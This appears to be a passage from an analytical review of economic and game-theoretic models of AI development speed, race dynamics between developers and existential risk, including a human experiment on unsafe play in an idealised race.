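The size of the gain also matters for AI. The ten-year jump removes about 0.011 of cumulative hazard, but in the illustrative calculation, arriving in year 5 instead of year 15 raises the step hazard by 0.061, more than five times as much.

### Assumptions that reverse the result

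The two calculations give different results because they make different assumptions about safety. In the illustrative one, safety improves with calendar time, so there is less of it if the technology arrives earlier. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, safety knowledge is part of technology, so it advances faster when the rest of technology does, and policy adjusts accordingly.

They give an example of how much depends on this. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and safety measures improve on a fixed schedule that faster technology cannot change. After t years, safety measures multiply the hazard by 1/(1 + t)², while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^n. If n is ½, the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is 2 percent. If faster progress raises n to 1½, the probability is about 17 percent after a century and 86 percent after ten thousand years, and it keeps rising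 towards certainty because safety cannot keep up with technology.

The result can also change if the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on the 2020 model, raised this possibility, and the 2024 version includes it. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1, experiments are equally dangerous whether they are run one after another or all at once, so speed doesn't change the total. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. This might apply to laboratories that run many experiments at once, if one accident makes the next harder to contain.

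A good policy response would greatly relax the condition. Once society is paying for safety, the critical value of ζ for a brief acceleration rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the simulation, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, so the critical value is 5. But this result depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories are at work, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates the benefit for this reason.

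The newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), presents the result as a best speed. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, growing faster makes people both richer and safer. Suppose the world has to cover a stretch of development that takes 100 years at normal speed. Existing technologies cause a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and experiments add 0.025 percent a year at normal speed, rising with the square of the speed. At m times the normal speed, the cumulative hazard is

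0.1/m + 0.025m

The total risk is 0.125 at normal speed, 0.1 at double speed and 0.125 at four times normal speed. Double speed is safest, and going faster than that raises the risk again. These figures are invented too, and if experiments were four times as dangerous, normal speed would be safest.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter that quotes the new version at length, concluded that risk can be outrun and that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. That goes further than the passages it quotes. If the best speed is above zero and the present carries some risk, a permanent halt is not the safest policy. But a world already moving faster than the best speed would become safer by slowing down.

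In slides for a conference talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) listed three things someone would have to believe before preferring faster AI development purely to reduce the total risk. First, AI would have to speed up technological development in general, and soon. Second, the hazard would have to come mainly from existing technologies, or rise not much more than in proportion to the speed of development. Third, governments would have to balance consumption against safety well. They added that the argument does not settle how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or whether to slow down particular kinds of AI.

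The belief about governments is the hardest to accept. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. The safety response could also come too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that if the values of a transformative AI become fixed before people realise that growth is raising the risk, people may never take the measures the model relies on.

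The belief that AI would speed up everything is doubtful for a different reason. AI might accelerate software within months while laws, hospitals and vaccine factories change at their usual pace. The case for speed is weaker the more society relies on these for protection.

### When the technology leaves a lasting danger

The illustrative calculation assumes that the technology's arrival ends the state hazard. But the arrival of nuclear weapons created a danger of nuclear war that has lasted as long as the weapons have existed, and advanced AI might likewise create a danger that lasts as long as people use it.

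Suppose arrival replaces the old yearly hazard of 0.005 with a new one of 0.002, which lasts until a permanent solution comes in year 100. Each year of waiting then adds only the difference, 0.003, in risk, and the best wait rises from 14 years to about 24. If the new hazard is 0.005 or more, waiting adds no risk, and every year of delay until the solution comes makes the world safer.

The answer changes again if the solution arrives a set time after the technology does. If people need 40 years of living with the technology to make it safe, they face the new hazard for 40 years whenever it arrives, so the best wait returns to 14 years. Which case applies depends on whether developing the solution requires the technology itself, as a method for controlling a new kind of AI probably would, or can proceed without it, as with a treaty that diplomats are already negotiating.

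AI may also create state risk before development is complete. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends only on how far capability advances. A pause stops the danger from training while it lasts, but the danger from operating existing models keeps building up. Slowing down without pausing also adds to the operating danger, because it means more months at each level of capability.

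*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a scenario with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, in which half of the cumulative hazard comes from state risk. If development took twice as long and nobody learned anything in the extra time, that half would double and the probability of catastrophe would rise to 87.5 percent. Slowing down would reduce the risk only if the extra months of safety research cut the slower path's total hazard by more than a third. Researchers would have twice as long to learn, so the scenario does not show that slowing down is dangerous.

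### Learning by waiting and learning by building

Some safety learning, such as proving theorems and training government inspectors, needs only time. Other learning needs a working system to study, and the earlier worked example showed that a delay helps this kind much more after such systems appear than before. A delay after they appear also reduces total risk much more than a delay before.

Suppose the technology is due in year 10 and researchers can learn only from prototypes, which appear in year 8. The values of s and k remain 0.005 and 0.2, but researchers learn quickly from the prototypes, with σ at 0.2 a year. Two years of study reduce the step hazard to 0.134, and the total probability of catastrophe is 16.8 percent. A five-year delay before the prototypes appear raises that probability to 18.9 percent, because researchers still have only two years to study them while the hazard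 s accumulates for five more years. A five-year delay after they appear lowers it to 11.7 percent.

Prototypes can be dangerous too. In this example, the later delay stops being worthwhile if keeping them running adds more than about 1.2 percent a year to the hazard. A laboratory that wants to learn by building would therefore do best with systems similar enough to the final technology to be informative, but too weak or too well contained to do much harm.

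The same trade-off affects when to pause. Gan points out that later safety research may be more productive, because there are better models to study, and that its results have less time to go out of date. But a later pause can't reduce the risks already taken. Researchers might learn the most from a pause near the end of development, but it might still be a poor choice if most of the danger comes earlier.

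Building can also show whether a technology is dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats this as a reason for going slowly that is separate from buying time to prevent harm, and allows for harms becoming harder to repair as a technology spreads. Suppose a new design has a 25 percent chance of containing a flaw that would certainly cause a catastrophe in wide use. A year of small trials that always exposes the flaw could remove that risk, leaving only the risk of the trials themselves, provided the developers would abandon or repair the design after a bad result. If they would release it anyway, the risk stays at 25 percent, and the year of waiting adds its own state hazard.

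## Predicting whether a near finish makes developers cut corners

The totals for a fast and a slow path assume some level of precaution, which a near finish might raise or lower. Researchers have studied this effect mainly with game theory, and with an experiment in which participants competed in a race for money.

### Skill, safety and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

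Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, most differences in skill are larger than 1, so cutting corners seldom changes the winner. If μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully careful team, however skilled.

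Suppose that μ is 2, that there are five teams with an enmity of 1, and that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Each team has one chance in five of winning. If one of them lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, or 0.005. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity, so the gain is 0.005 times the safety level. The cost is an extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the one case in five in which the team would have won anyway, or 0.002. The gain exceeds the cost as long as the safety level is above 0.4, so teams keep cutting until they reach 0.4. In general, the equilibrium is

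safety level = μ / (enmity × number of teams)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Enmity lowers it because losing hurts more.

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes matters worse. The table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas with μ at 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
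|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so disaster is likely when all the teams are weak. If every team also knows the others' capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between the best team and the runner-up. The best team's safety level is that gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake it. With an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.2 gives an 80 percent chance of disaster, and a gap of 1 gives none.

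There are exceptions. Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when μ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67 percent if every team knows all the capabilities and 78 percent if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because a weak team is less likely to win. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

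### What a near finish could change

Like the payoff table, this model contains no date, so a near finish matters only if it changes the number of teams, their enmity, what they know or how much skill counts. It could change several of these at once. Suppose there are five teams far from the finish, with an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of anybody's capability. As the finish approaches, three run out of money, governments take an interest and enmity rises to 1, and the remaining two learn both teams' capabilities. Although there are fewer competitors, the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 42 percent. If three teams had dropped out and nothing else had changed, the risk would have fallen to zero.

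Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, suggest a more direct link between nearness and danger. In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins. They add luck, so that a competitor whose score is g higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mg))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 99 percent when it is 50. Cutting corners is tempting only if a small lead makes a real difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, unless states know each other's capabilities, greater decisiveness always increases the risk, provided there is any risk to begin with.

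They argue that races become more decisive as success comes closer, because developers then know what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could predict how much an extra year of work would achieve. Two years later the estimates had narrowed, and the effect of extra effort was more predictable.

The argument is plausible, but a race can be close to its end and still depend on luck. Two drug companies each one clinical trial away from approval are very near the finish, yet neither can do much to make its own drug work. A near finish is probably decisive if the last step to advanced AI is a larger version of a known training run, but it need not be if the last step requires an idea that nobody has had yet.

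Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when luck makes small leads count for less, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. In their plotted example, the ranking switches when m is 6, so secrecy is safer than openness only in very decisive races.

### Races with few steps

*To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, models a race whose length can vary. Two developers must each complete W steps. In each round, a developer either plays safe, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or plays unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps. The developers also split a market worth b each round, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie.

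Unsafe play carries two risks. The first is a setback that wipes out all of a developer's earnings. Its probability over the whole race is p for a developer that always plays unsafe, and half that for one that plays unsafe half the time. The second is being caught, which can happen in any round of unsafe play and leaves the developer with no earnings for that round.

Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means playing safe in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move. They compare earnings and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating the best response, so the model predicts which strategy will spread through the population.

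The prediction depends largely on how the prize per step, B/W, compares with the market b. In the main example B is 10,000 and b is 4, so the two are equal when W is 2,500. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, 25 times the market, and developers care about little except winning. In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and developers care about the income along the way. Han and his co-authors call the first case the early regime and the second the late regime.

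In the 100-step race, suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5) but face a 60% risk of a setback (p = 0.6), and ignore the small income from the market. Two safe developers share 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 50 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds, which would give them 75 each per round, but the setback risk reduces this to 30. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins and expects 150 × 0.4, or 60 per round, while the safe one gets nothing.

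| Your average payoff per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You are safe | 50 | 0 |
| You are unsafe | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but only because of the value chosen for p. Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when 75 × (1 − p) is greater than 50, which means a setback risk below 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. To see which strategy spreads, imagine a population that is half safe and half unsafe. Safe developers average 25 and unsafe ones average 112.5 × (1 − p), so caution spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. This gives three zones:

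- In the innovation zone, where p is below 0.33, unsafe play is better for the developers as a group, and it spreads.
- In the dilemma zone, from 0.33 to 0.78, safe play is better for the group, but unsafe play spreads.
- In the compliance zone, above 0.78, safe play is better for the group, and it spreads.

Regulation that forces developers to be careful helps only in the dilemma zone. Developers are careful without it in the compliance zone, and it makes them worse off in the innovation zone.

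The dilemma zone grows with more competitors. If five teams race instead of two, the lower boundary stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

Copying the rival does not help in a short race. A conditionally safe developer falls behind in the first round and never catches up, because both developers then move at the same speed. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, reach the same conclusion for a race of random length that averages W rounds. The threat of retaliation encourages cooperation in most repeated dilemmas, but here retaliation comes too late to affect who wins.

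Both boundaries depend on debatable assumptions. The innovation zone exists because the model scores developers by their average payoff per round, and two unsafe developers win the same 10,000 as two safe ones, only sooner. Measured by total winnings, each safe developer gets 5,000 and each unsafe one expects 5,000 × (1 − p), which is less at any level of risk. The innovation zone then disappears, and the dilemma zone runs from 0 to 0.67. The per-round average makes sense for a company that can start another equally profitable race as soon as this one ends, but less sense for a prize that comes only once, as supremacy in AI supposedly would.

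The upper boundary depends on developers imitating each other. A developer that instead calculates its payoffs and expects its rival to be safe compares 50 with 150 × (1 − p), so it stays safe whenever p is above 0.67. If it expects its rival to be unsafe, it plays unsafe at any risk short of certainty, because a safe loser gets no prize. Mutual caution and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria above 0.67, as in the revised payoff table of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Even a very high risk does not guarantee caution among developers who distrust each other.

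### Why caution spreads in long races

In a very long race the prize hardly matters, so developers compare income per round. With b at 4, c at 1, s at 1.5 and no detection, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 2 each before setbacks. The unsafe pair therefore does better than the safe pair as long as p is below 0.50.

Conditional caution is now a strong strategy. A conditionally safe developer earns 1 per round with a cautious partner and about 2 with an unsafe rival, which it copies after losing a little in the first round. An unsafe developer earns 2 × (1 − p) against either type. In a population that is half conditional and half unsafe, conditional developers average 1.5, so their strategy spreads when p is above 0.25. Developers that are always safe do much worse because an unsafe rival can take most of their market in every round. Their strategy spreads only when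 p is above 0.64.

When p is between 0.25 and 0.50, developers are too cautious by the model's own standard, because they play safe although they would earn more if they all took the risk. Han et al. conclude that a government should encourage risk-taking in this range, for example by monitoring less.

That recommendation depends on the payoff formula's questionable assumption that a conditional developer facing an unsafe rival bears no setback risk of its own, even though it plays unsafe in every round but the first. If it bore nearly the same risk as its rival, its average payoff would be (1 + 2 × (1 − p))/2, and conditional caution would spread only when p is above 0.50. Caution becomes better for the group at the same threshold, so there would be no excess of caution to correct.

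The version of the model with shared setbacks leads to the same numbers. If an unsafe developer's setback also wipes out half of its rival's earnings, the boundary for conditional caution moves from 0.25 to 0.33. If it wipes out all of them, the boundary moves to 0.50. Sharing setbacks makes unsafe play more common in long races, because cautious developers lose the protection that made their strategy attractive. In short races it changes neither boundary, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has no prize for the setback to reduce.

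These shared losses fall only on the competitors. Suppose a setback also harms people outside the race by 2 per round for each developer. Counting this harm, two unsafe developers each contribute 2 × (1 − p) − 2p per round. This is less than the 1 from safe play whenever p is above 0.25, so the caution that seemed excessive becomes worthwhile. The case for encouraging risk in long races is therefore weak for a technology whose failure could kill people who have no stake in the race.

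Detecting unsafe play matters in long races because it reduces the income from each round. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe play, two unsafe developers earn 1.5 each per round instead of 2. Safe play then becomes better for the group at a setback risk of 0.33, and conditional caution spreads above 0.17. If inspectors catch more than about 71 percent, unsafe play is worse for the group even without setbacks. In a short race the same inspections have very little effect, because a developer that loses a few rounds' income can still win the prize.

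### Few steps and a near date

In the model, "early" and "late" refer to how many steps a technology needs, not how long it takes. A technology that needs 100 steps of six months each is in the early regime even though it is 50 years away, while one that needs 10,000 steps of an hour each is in the late regime even though it is about 14 months away. The size of the prize, B, matters as much as the number of steps. If B were 10 million instead of 10,000, the prize in the 10,000-step race would be worth 1,000 per step, and developers would behave as they do in a short race.

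A forecast that AI will arrive in three years is therefore not enough to predict whether developers will cut corners. That also depends on how much they earn before the finish compared with what they expect to win at the end. Companies with large and growing sales could lose some of that income if they are caught, while a laboratory with no products has only the prize at stake.

The model also compares short races with long ones rather than following one long race towards its end, and its three strategies don't depend on how many steps remain. At the start of a 10,000-step race, the prize is worth 1 per step, a quarter of the market. With 100 steps left, it is worth 100 per remaining step. A developer that reconsidered its strategy at that point would face the incentives of a short race, so it might abandon the caution it had kept up for thousands of steps.

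A near finish can also make it easier for the leader to be cautious and still win. With 100 steps left, a safe leader needs 100 rounds, in which an unsafe rival covers 150 steps, so the leader must be more than 50 steps ahead to win. With 10 steps left, a lead of more than 5 is enough. A developer that is 20 steps ahead might therefore feel forced to cut corners with 100 steps left, but could win safely over the last 10. Its rival would by then have little reason to race, unless it hoped for an accident. Models in which rivals adjust their speed continuously, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, are better suited to studying these changes in strategy.

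Han and his co-authors mention another gap in their model, which is that unsafe play never lengthens the race. A real accident might destroy public trust and delay everybody. A developer that expected this would have an extra reason to be careful near the finish, when a delay would do it the most harm.

### An experiment on falling behind

In 2024 and 2025, Fernández Domingos and Han tested a small version of this race with real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the task. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose Safe, which moved it one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. The payoffs per round matched those of the model without detection. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending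 after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers kept their round earnings and faced no setback.

| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after round one |
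|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers predicted in advance that people would play safer at 90 percent than at 60, but found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict their play, and it did not. People played Unsafe more often at 10 percent, by about a third of a standard deviation. That difference is only just statistically significant, and the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that the first results differed from their model.

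When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people responded to their rival. In a simple analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player with a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one. Part of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two players who both like to take risks will seem to copy each other. In the main analysis, the ratio was about 1.9 for a player whose own last move was safe. It fell to 1.3, narrowly missing statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play.

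The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn an even chance into 57 percent. This result was significant when the analysis accounted for the player's first move (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.11). But among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to play it again. Even the fullest analysis explained little of the variation between choices.

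The game's rules may also have produced the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe at no risk and earn more in every round. A company that falls behind in AI is not protected in this way, because its system could cause a disaster without being the first or the best. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, suggests that the response to falling behind depends on the rivalry. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model, a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low.

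Every pair in the experiment had a rival and raced under the same stopping rule, so the results cannot show whether competition made people less careful or whether a nearer finish would have. Researchers could test the effect of a nearer finish directly by telling some pairs that they had 5 rounds left and others that they had 50, then comparing their choices in the same round.

The experiment does show that people can depart far from an imitation model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model accompanying the experiment, at its main setting, predicted Unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk. People played Unsafe between 55 and 65 percent of the time at all three. A version of the model with much more random behaviour fits them better but makes less definite predictions about what developers will do.

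Pham and colleagues also had seven AI language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. The rival's previous move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's. Some models may not have followed the game at all. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Simulated races between language models are therefore poor evidence of how human developers behave near a finish.

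## Finding when rivals slow down without being forced

A developer that can watch its rival and change speed at any time can slow down, see whether the rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh built their September 2026 model to find out when this is enough to keep two firms that care only about profit at a safe pace without a government forcing them.

A firm moving at full speed (a speed of 1) gains one unit of capability a year. The safety threshold represents the state of safety research and of the institutions overseeing AI, and it rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a state risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

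Before a disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

A unit of a firm's own progress therefore raises its profit at rate α, and a unit of its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

### When slowing down pays both firms

Suppose the hazard is the same, λ, at any distance above the threshold, and that the two firms start level with each other and exactly on it. If both keep to the threshold forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. For each unit of current profit, this future is worth

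1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race forever, profits grow at the full rate, α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the yearly hazard that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the yearly profit growth they give up. If α − β is 0.10 a year and g is 0.5, pacing lowers profit growth by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile when the hazard is at least 5 percent a year. With r at 0.15 and a hazard of 8 percent, pacing is worth 10 years of current profits and racing is worth 7.7.

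The firms count only their own lost profits. When the risk of disaster is 4 percent a year, both prefer to race, even though the risk reaches 33 percent within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about the wider harm.

### When each firm would stick to it

The 5 percent cutoff comes from comparing two futures, in each of which both firms act alike. Whether either firm would slow down also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange.

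The September model compares a racing strategy, in which a firm always moves at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may race a little further but then waits for its rival, unless safety is so far behind that it prefers to keep racing. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then follow it at speed g. They pause until safety catches up if they are slightly above the threshold, but race if they are far above it.

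Fudenberg and Koh require an equilibrium to hold from any position the race might reach. The table gives their conditions for a constant hazard, with α = 0.20, β = 0.10 and g = 0.5.

| Yearly hazard | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β), or 5% | yes | no |
| from 5% to 10% | yes | yes |
| above (1 − g)α, or 10% | no | yes |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the joint comparison. A firm that starts level with its rival and races alone faces the same danger as if both raced. It also earns at least as much, because its rival is no further ahead than if both raced. So it will not accept a pacing arrangement worth less than mutual racing.

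The upper cutoff comes from the case where a firm on the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Slowing to speed g reduces the leader's growth by (1 − g)α, or 10 percentage points a year, but avoids all danger until the rival catches up. The rival advances at the same speed either way, so β makes no difference. If the hazard is above 10 percent, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival never will.

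Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer mutual pacing but can get stuck racing. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it would disappear if a rival's progress did a firm no harm. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. That difference of only 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race. The leader would slow down if it expected the rival to start pacing once they were level.

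Firms can also wait so long that they no longer want to pace. With r at 0.15 and a hazard of 8 percent, two evenly matched firms would accept a pause of at most about 2.3 years while safety catches up. If they are so far above the threshold that catching up would take longer, they prefer to race, although they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

Threats do not lower the 5 percent cutoff. The firms could agree to pace and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing to both firms. Cooperation doesn't always mean safety either. If the firms are patient enough that r + λ is less than α, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, and outsiders would bear the extra danger.

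### Danger, safety progress and patience

A higher hazard favours pacing because it raises the expected loss from racing. Faster safety progress also favours pacing because firms that follow the threshold give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 percent to 1 and 2 percent.

With a constant hazard, then, racing remains an equilibrium under very fast safety progress only if crossing the threshold is almost harmless. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1. A racing firm pulls away from safety at only 1 − g units a year, so as g approaches 1, the danger of racing shrinks along with the growth it brings. With the example's figures, racing remains an equilibrium if each unit above the threshold adds no more than 1 percentage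 point to the yearly hazard. If g is 0.9 and each unit adds the full percentage point, the probability of disaster is 5 percent in the first ten years of a race and 36 percent in the first thirty.

Patience matters only when the hazard grows during the race, because the discount rate r cancels out of the condition for a constant hazard. When the hazard rises with distance, most of the danger lies in later years, and an impatient firm gives those years little weight. If the firms discounted at 20 percent instead of 15, they would keep racing even with a hazard that rises twice as steeply.

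### What each side can see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but real companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a lag of L years. Each firm paces as long as everything it sees is consistent with its rival pacing, and races otherwise.

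A firm that breaks the agreement can race unnoticed for L years and build a lead of (1 − g)L units. Its rival then races too but cannot close the gap, because both are now at full speed. The table gives the longest lag L at which pacing remains an equilibrium, calculated from the paper's formula with the example's figures.

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
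| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | any lag |

Hidden progress does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Racing remains an equilibrium outcome at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to evaluators working inside the company. In this version, danger begins only at release, which leaves out accidents with unreleased models.

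*Racing to Ruin*, from July, models a race with no safety progress, in which a firm that stops can't start again. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival were no longer advancing. Rivalry moves that point further out. With one set of the paper's values, and taking a unit of time as a year, firms stop after 1.0 years if they split the market evenly whatever they do. If the more capable firm gets a larger share, the front-runner stops after between 1.9 and 3.5 years.

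If firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster. Suppose profits depend on capability as in the September example, r is 0.15 and the hazard is 25 percent a year. Each firm would willingly stop if its rival immediately did the same. But if firms take more than five years on average to notice a stop, the first to stop loses too much ground and remains exposed to the danger from its rival's development for too long, so neither stops.

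Whether firms stop also depends on trust. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster monitoring can then make matters worse at first, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second, and if both wait, neither stops. Still faster monitoring makes immediate stopping an equilibrium again.

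Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is more dangerous than secrecy in very decisive races, which seems to contradict the case for revealing progress. The difference arises because each state in their model chooses its safety level only once. A state that knows its rival's capability can judge how close the race is, but it cannot reward the rival's restraint. They acknowledge that information would play a different role if states could respond to each other.

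Cold War history has examples of both dangers. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that accurate information might have prevented that race. By contrast, the United States learned from the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 that its rival was slightly ahead. The US government had treated its own satellite programme as a low priority, but it launched a satellite four months later.

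### Waiting until the technology is safe

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when rival states would use a technology before learning how to limit its risks. States gain knowledge by chance as time passes, and a state that reaches the third of three levels can use the technology without any danger. Before that, it can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is the enmity between the states.

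Suppose two states are level at the second stage. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose e/2. A state that instead tries the weaker version ends the contest with probability f, by winning or by causing a disaster. It avoids the expected loss in those cases, but it runs a risk d of disaster. Waiting is therefore at least as good when

f × e/2 ≤ d

If f is 12 percent and d is 1 percent, both states can wait as long as e is no more than about 0.17. Above that, it is worth trying the weaker version even while the rival waits. The states in this model do not discount the future, so they would not decide differently if the safe technology were closer, unless that also changed the enmity, the chance of success or the risk.

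Making a technology safer can also increase the total danger here. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, states always use their most powerful version if a single use carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither state uses the technology while one is behind, and if the one behind catches up, both use the weaker version. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both to always use their most powerful version.

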